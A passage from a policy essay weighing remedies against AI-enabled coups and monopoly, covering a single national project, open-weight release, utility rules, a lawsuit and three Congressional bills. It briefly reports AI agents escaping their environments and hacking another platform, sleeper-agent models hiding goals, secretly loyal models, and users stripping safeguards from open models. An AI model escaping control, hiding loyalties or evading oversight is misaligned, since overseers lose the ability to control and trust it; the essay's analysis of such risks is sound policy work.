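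They argue that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If the market is worth $300 billion and developing a competitive model costs $100 billion, two companies can split the market and both make money.

So far, events support them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were holding up, but the companies had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he expected. Some of his deadlines have yet to pass. Meanwhile, the government has put pressure on AI companies in other ways. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard) reports that in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Leicht thinks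 the United States is close to a public-private partnership "in all but name". Such a partnership would give the president much of the control that worries opponents of a single project, without the pause that its supporters want.

### One chain of command

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. One worry, also found in Forethought's report on coups, is that few outsiders could properly inspect a lone project's models. They add that the project would have no Western rival with a reason to expose malpractice. It could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. It would also grow close to the government, since a president can give more time to supervising one project than to each of five.

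Some people who want the United States to plan for such a project share this fear. Gladstone AI's report warns that even if everything else goes well, a small group will end up controlling the technology, and that the project will have failed if they use it against American ideals. It therefore recommends building in checks from the beginning. Designers would have to decide how many people must approve a major decision and how to verify the instructions given to the most dangerous models. An oversight team would talk to the researchers directly instead of relying on their managers' accounts.

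But the report admits that security requires the controlling group to stay small. A smaller group has fewer people a spy could recruit, but also fewer who might notice an abuse. Separate companies face this trade-off too, but if one gets it wrong, the others still have their own AI.

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become very powerful. A company with rivals sells access to its models because it would otherwise lose customers, but a single project would do so only because a rule required it, and the people running the project might be able to change that rule.

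Aschenbrenner's answer depends on the institutions that restrain governments now, including generals who disobey illegal orders. But he writes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. AI could replace the generals' soldiers too, and the long record of civilian control over weapons comes from a time when people had to fire them. Aschenbrenner therefore relies on people in government refusing orders, even though he assumes that employees' refusal would no longer stop a chief executive.

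Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's scenario would have much more reason to end the race, even at some risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson also think that how well a project is run matters more than the number of projects. That makes the choice harder, because the same government would have to either restrain itself in a single project or regulate several.

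### Winning abroad and losing at home

The usual reason for hurrying is that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes the race self-defeating. (Futerman is also behind the 2023 essay that called for a shared battle against AI companies.)

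If China expected a successful American project to leave it helpless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. If the project survived, it might lose control of its system, which would be terrible because the system could overwhelm armies. If the project kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States as over China, so a project meant to save democracy from a Chinese dictatorship could lead to a dictatorship in the United States.

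Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off holding back if each could trust the other. Suppose each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because 10 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should also race, because 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

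How much trust is enough depends on the risks. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States will build one. By the same arithmetic, waiting would be the better choice if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could do this because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems less likely in late 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots to the public.

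The model also treats each country as a single player, which hides the danger of a coup, because a dictatorship would be a loss for the United States but not for the dictator. A president who expected to command the project might prefer racing to mutual restraint, even if nearly everyone he governed would be worse off. This strengthens the case against a single project, but it also gives less reason to expect the cooperation Katzke and Futerman hope for.

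Their argument is mainly against a race. A project that merged the American companies to slow them down, under an agreement with China, would avoid much of the danger of war and accidents, but a few people would still be in charge of it.

### Giving the models to everyone

Developers could publish the technology instead of guarding it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early case for openness in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access to the models.

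Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a broader version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and oppose policies that try to keep it out of the wrong hands by restricting who can have it. According to Velikov's summary, they think such policies create single points of failure and concentrate power. If only two companies have capable models, for example, a thief or a would-be dictator needs to control only one or two organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient enough to withstand an attack, whoever has the technology.

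They similarly argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet seen need a stronger justification, especially when less restrictive remedies exist. This is reasonable for harms that society can recover from, but less convincing for a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague, since a government that waited for proof might have no chance to act on it. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years would dispute that premise.

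The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos gave the argument a concrete case. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limiting access left control with a few companies, while the government and the industry underfunded defences against cyberattacks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier.

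Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for wide access to AI in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, which The Wall Street Journal published on July 28, 2026, and at greater length two weeks later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to AI in general, and says the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Forethought's researchers, who don't share Meta's commercial interest, also worry about exclusive access.

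Courts are a favourable example, though, because a lawsuit has two sides and a judge. Giving everyone an expert virologist would not protect people in the same way, since one person can release a virus while millions wait for a vaccine. Zuckerberg says there is little precedent for judging this risk. He suggests controlling dangerous materials rather than knowledge, approving new treatments faster, and changing course if harmful examples emerge.

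By then, however, nobody could recall the model. Leicht points out that US officials accepted the release of Fable 5 because of filters that made it refuse dangerous requests, and that users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. They could also undo any training that made it refuse to help with a coup. An open model would then be useful to a general's opponents, but it would also give the general an assistant that no developer could switch off.

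The cost of chips and servers also limits how far open release can equalise power. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that if American companies published superintelligence, China could download it and build more data centres to run it. Likewise, within a country, a government that could run a million copies of a model would have a far larger workforce than a citizens' group that could run ten copies of the same model. The best open-weight models also trail the closed ones by a few months, and Cotra worries about leads of that sort.

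Zuckerberg proposes free access for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants more computing power. An auction would give computing power to the people who value it most only if they could afford it. He also acknowledges that a self-improving AI system could pose a bigger problem, because it might get a hundred times as much out of each unit of electricity. With just over 1% of the world's computing capacity, such a system could outdo all the rest combined. His answer is that Meta and other companies must keep up with self-improvement while devoting most of their capacity to the public. But the balance of power would then depend on how a few companies used their data centres.

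Meta has an obvious commercial interest in what Zuckerberg proposes. It has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, 2026), and a company that is behind in selling models loses less by giving some away. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* says the future he describes is mainly good for Meta. He promised to release only "some" models, and most people would use an assistant that Meta runs. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* says the essay is strongest as a warning about concentrated power and weakest when it treats Meta's own design as the cure. Zuckerberg gave Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, but he controls the company, so he has a lot of influence over who sits on the board.

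The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Open-weight models are a good remedy for one kind of unaccountable power because they let customers leave a supplier. If the hospital whose supplier cut it off had downloaded a model, it could have kept its appointment system running. But open weights don't oblige a developer to explain its decisions, and they do little against a ruler who controls the data centres.

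### Designs in between

Governments could also leave the companies separate but put them under shared rules. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies should need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. The leading company might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, to keep its lead from growing too large.

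In the summer of 2026, the heads of three frontier companies published plans of this kind, which The Next Web compares in *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, modelled on the aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman proposes an international forum modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog.

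A president could most easily abuse a federal agency, by delaying the models of a company that refused his demands, while the companies could most easily abuse an industry-funded body, by writing tests that only they could afford to pass. Courts and Congress could stop either abuse, but only if they knew about it. Leicht fears that intelligence agencies will take over the testing and classify the results, so he wants civilian agencies and outside evaluators to do much of it. He also wants Congress to legislate soon, because laws passed after a crisis tend to give the executive more power.

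Another compromise is a single project with very limited powers. Hadshar and Davidson describe one that would only train and safety-test the basic model, then share access with many companies that would adapt and sell it. Customers would have a choice, and the project couldn't charge them monopoly prices. But a loyalty hidden in the basic model might carry over to every product built on it. The companies adapting the model would be best placed to discover this, provided they had enough access.

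An international project would bring in other governments as a check. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one. In a Forethought interview, Hadshar discusses Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The United States would probably lead such a project and could try to use it for its own ends. Its partners could object, and some could obstruct it. For example, the Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying machines to make the project's chips, though this would matter less once the project had all the chips it needed.

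If the project succeeded, it might also become very powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. An international body that only inspected other people's projects would be safer in this respect, because its managers would have no superintelligence to misuse. They could still lie about what they found, but governments with their own intelligence services would have some chance of catching them.

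A public project could also operate beside private ones, as some economic models recommend. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories overseen by Congress, with local or regional utilities running the data centres. Google and others could remain private developers. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. The proposal applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets, and Anthropic's record share sale has made that look less likely.

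Some of Schneier's readers objected that they wouldn't trust the current administration with such a laboratory. A president could appoint loyal managers and use its models against his opponents. Congress could cut the laboratory's funding, and private companies would still have comparable systems that the president didn't directly command. The laboratory could also help restrain those companies, because the government would employ people who could build these models and tell when a company's explanation made no sense. But those people would need to keep working near the frontier, and a president who disliked their findings could dismiss them or ask Congress to close the laboratory.

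## Which remedies would reduce both dangers

A public laboratory might restrain the AI companies, but a president could misuse it. Similarly, a remedy that weakens a monopoly may speed up the race, and one that slows the race may strengthen whoever runs the state. The table compares eight remedies. Effects marked "sourced" are those the named writers argue for or find in a model. Effects marked "inferred" are judged from how the remedy would work and deserve less confidence.

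| Remedy | Market power | Seizure by a company head | Seizure by a head of government | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up companies or separating layers | Lowers it (sourced: Narechania and Sitaraman) | Lowers the risk somewhat (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) | Worse if it adds frontier companies (sourced: Gan) |
| Public-utility and non-discrimination rules | Limit its abuse (sourced: Narechania and Sitaraman) | Little effect on models kept for internal use (inferred) | Could help him, if suppliers lose the right to refuse (inferred) | Slightly better if they cap the winner's profits (inferred) |
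| Exemption for pacing agreements | Raises it (sourced: Teachout) | Mixed: smaller leads, but weaker rivalry (inferred) | Raises the risk if he can withdraw it (inferred) | Better if companies keep to the pace (sourced: Gan) |
| Statutory limits on capability | Could raise it by burdening small firms (sourced: von Thun) | Lower the risk if they cover internal models (inferred) | Little effect unless they bind the government (inferred) | Better (sourced: Bueno de Mesquita) |
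| Single project | Replaces several firms with a public monopoly (inferred) | Raises the risk from whoever runs the project (sourced: Forethought) | Raises the risk (sourced: Hadshar and Davidson) | Better at home, uncertain abroad (sourced: Hadshar and Davidson) |
| Open-weight release | Lowers it for models, not for chips or servers (sourced: Narechania and Sitaraman) | Lowers the risk if companies release their best models (inferred) | Mixed: his opponents get AI, but he can strip out its safeguards (inferred) | Perhaps better if release is immediate (inferred) |
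| Audits for secret loyalties | No effect (inferred) | Lower the risk (sourced: Forethought) | No help against open obedience (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) |
| Government purchasing from several suppliers | Lowers it slightly (inferred) | Lowers the risk (sourced: Forethought) | Little effect if he can make the same demands of all of them (inferred) | Could be worse, by keeping more companies in the race (inferred) |

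None of the eight remedies helps in every respect. Statutory limits on capability come closest, provided they cover both the models a company keeps for itself and those a government runs.

The first row combines two remedies that would affect racing differently. Splitting a frontier company in two would add a competitor, while barring a cloud company from owning a model maker would not change the number of competitors.

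The effect of an exemption depends on what it permits. A bipartisan bill announced in July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Such a law would do little harm to competition but would not slow the race much either.

### Safeguards against coups

The safeguards Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose in the Forethought report begin with rules about what AI may do for people in power. Companies would write some of these rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments. Models would have to follow the law, and those that do AI research would have to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Other rules would bar officials from using government AI to serve partisan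 interests, and prevent any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. The rule on military AI would be hard to pass in the United States, where the president is commander-in-chief of all the armed forces.

A contract helps only if someone notices when the customer breaks it. Suppose a contract forbids an interior ministry from using a model to track opposition politicians. If the ministry runs its own copy, the company may never find out. If the model refuses such requests and the ministry cannot retrain it, the ministry has to persuade someone at the company to build a different one. Forethought therefore wants companies to enforce their terms with technical safeguards and let several independent groups look for ways around them. Companies would also have to guard any version of a model that lacks these safeguards, even from their own senior executives.

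Auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and its training code. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them, so the danger has some basis in fact. But Forethought warns that auditors may find very little if the company's technology is far ahead of theirs.

The report also recommends sharing advanced AI among several independent institutions. It describes the danger that plotters could use AI to find weak points in a constitution. A court or an opposition party with an equally good system might find them first. Releasing a model's weights would make it available to anyone who might want to make a virus. Sharing the model with twenty institutions would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the institutions.

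Forethought admits that a leader who wanted to seize power could first remove many of these safeguards, but replies that no leader could remove all of them alone. A president cannot delete a refusal that a company has built into its model, and a chief executive cannot dismiss government inspectors. Forethought also thinks that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards might keep them from considering one. And since today's leaders do not know which of them will get the opportunity, they all have a reason to support safeguards now. These replies are sensible, but the first fails if the president and the chief executive are working together.

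### Tools against monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman would borrow from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which governs businesses such as railways and electricity suppliers. One of its tools is structural separation, which stops a company that controls an essential service from competing with the customers who depend on it. Google, for example, supplies cloud services to Anthropic and also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Under a strict separation, it would have to give up one of these businesses.

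A non-discrimination rule would let Google keep both businesses but make it serve Anthropic on the same terms as its own engineers. Regulators could also limit prices, or require companies to make their systems compatible so that customers can switch more easily. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules that apply in advance to work better than antitrust cases, which start after a company has done harm. They also think governments could offer public alternatives to private AI services.

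In their EPC commentary, Riekeles and von Thun suggest treating both cloud services and large models as public utilities, with a duty to operate safely as well as to treat customers fairly. They also propose fiduciary duties, the highest standard of care in law, which require someone to act in another's interest. An AI company with a fiduciary duty to its users could not design a chatbot to keep lonely people talking just to sell more subscriptions.

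The difficulty is deciding whose interests the company must serve. If it owes the duty to its customers, and one of them is an ambitious general, the duty might make its models more loyal to him. Riekeles and von Thun want the companies to act in the public interest too, which would rule out helping him. But that duty would be harder to carry out than a trustee's duty to one child, because people disagree about what is good for the public.

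### Where the two lists help each other

There is reason to act early against both coups and monopolies. Forethought wants its safeguards in place before AI can give plotters meaningful help, and Narechania and Sitaraman warn that delay gives companies time to entrench their economic and political power. Both sets of remedies would also reduce dependence on a single supplier. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several companies, and Narechania and Sitaraman worry that the failure of one company or one location could damage critical infrastructure.

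Forethought's advice on purchasing works only if the suppliers are independent. An army might buy from three model makers that all run their models in the same company's data centres. Whoever controlled the data centres could switch off all three models, and perhaps tamper with them. Structural separation would stop the data centres' owner from also owning one of the model makers, but it would not create more data centres. The army would still need to spread its models across several cloud providers.

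The lists conflict over whether a company may refuse a customer. An electricity company may not cut off a household because it dislikes the owner's politics. If a model maker had the same duty to serve everyone, a president could argue that it had no right to refuse his surveillance agency a service it sold to supermarkets. Forethought's safeguards depend on companies being able to refuse. Lawmakers could reconcile the two by letting a company forbid a use as long as it forbids that use to every customer. They would still need to pair the antimonopoly tools with Forethought's rules for officials, because a fair price and a choice of suppliers do not stop a government from misusing what it buys.

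### A lawsuit to stop the race

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other groups in a letter urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The signatories included consumer and democracy groups such as Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, as well as AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Together they were close to the coalition Deogin had called for in 2023.

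On November 12, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI did not discover for days. The complaint then quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their products. It gives Amodei's 25% as the chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Torres gave the same figure as the chance that everyone dies, which is a narrower outcome.

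These plaintiffs, who include one of America's best-known consumer groups, believe such warnings and write that the "Defendants are not wrong". Many other critics of monopoly treat the warnings as marketing.

Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Despite its name, the law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone harmed a competitor. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

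If the plaintiffs won, a state judge would gain power over the pace of AI development. This power would have better checks than most, because higher courts could overturn the judge's order and the president could not dismiss the judge. The companies would also be obeying a court instead of risking an antitrust violation by agreeing on a pace among themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business are now defendants in two cases, one over an alleged agreement to slow AI development and the other over their failure to stop it.

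However, a judge is badly placed to run a freeze. The court would have to decide which research counts as progress towards superintelligence, check whether the companies had stopped, and say when they could resume. The companies would keep their customers, data centres and existing models, so their market power would shrink only if companies outside the case caught up. The race would then continue without them. An order against five companies' business practices might also not stop the federal government from building its own models.

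### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the job to a new federal regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

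FRONTIER is the least demanding and contains no binding federal safety standards. Under MONITOR, a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters for coups, because an executive could misuse an unreleased model. But an evaluator looking for help with bioweapons will not necessarily notice a model's loyalty to the chief executive, so the standards would have to include tests for it.

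SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Because a regulator would set the limits, rivals would not have to trust one another to keep them.

Rules like these could burden small firms, but lawmakers can exempt those firms. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version of FRONTIER, explains that a developer had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, which is more than most start-ups have ever spent. A critic of monopoly could support a rule like that, but none of the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe in the three bills would separate cloud companies from model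 makers or require anyone to share a data centre.

All three bills would give the power to block a model to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. The bills include some checks. Under the July version of FRONTIER, state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A federal government that favoured a company therefore could not protect it completely. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry. Their independence is already a pressing question, because the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

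SAFE's sponsors promise due process, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the power to stop a model in an emergency "targeted" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that the commerce secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without most of the system that is supposed to inform the decision.

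### A regulator worth capturing

A regulator strong enough to stop OpenAI would be useful to a president who wanted OpenAI's help. He could appoint a loyal commerce secretary, have the secretary block a new OpenAI model, and offer to lift the block if the company built him a version that put his orders above the law.

The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic, labeling it a supply chain risk after it insisted on keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Schiff called this a "hostile, dictatorial kind of an act", according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*. Yet his own MONITOR Act would require executive branch approval for every release of an advanced model.

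A licensing system is especially easy to abuse, because a company needs the government's approval and an official can punish it by doing nothing. If a company may release a model unless the government blocks it, an official who wants to stop the release has to issue an order, which the company can challenge in court. SAFE could have the same weakness as MONITOR if evaluators could hold up a release by never finishing their tests. A deadline for decisions would help with both.

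Another safeguard is to limit when the government may block a model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would do this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

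Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft also has a gap that matters for coups, because the government could not block a model just for being secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive. Such a model has not escaped its developer's control, so the government could block it only if it was about to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The conditions that protect a company from a bad president would therefore also protect a bad chief executive. Adding secret loyalties to the grounds for blocking a model would close the gap, but a president could then accuse any company he disliked of having a secretly loyal model, so a court would need to see the evidence.

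Congress could also have its own technical staff, as Forethought proposes, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's experts to judge whether a blocked model was really dangerous. The bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Critics of federal power have reason to welcome this, because state laws and state attorneys general would give companies and the public recourse outside the federal government.

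Limits on the government's use of AI would make a captured regulator less valuable. The HALO Act, described in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), would put into law safeguards on the use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, including a clear chain of command. This helps investigators find out who gave an illegal order, but it doesn't stop an illegal order from the person at the top. To prevent such an order, Congress would need something closer to Forethought's rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

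The objection is weaker because the US government already has such a power, having used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Rejecting the three bills would not take that power away from a president. A new law could require written reasons and a quick hearing, and could make an emergency order lapse after two weeks unless a judge renewed it. Congress would also have to put the same limits on the export powers, or a president could use them to avoid the new procedure.
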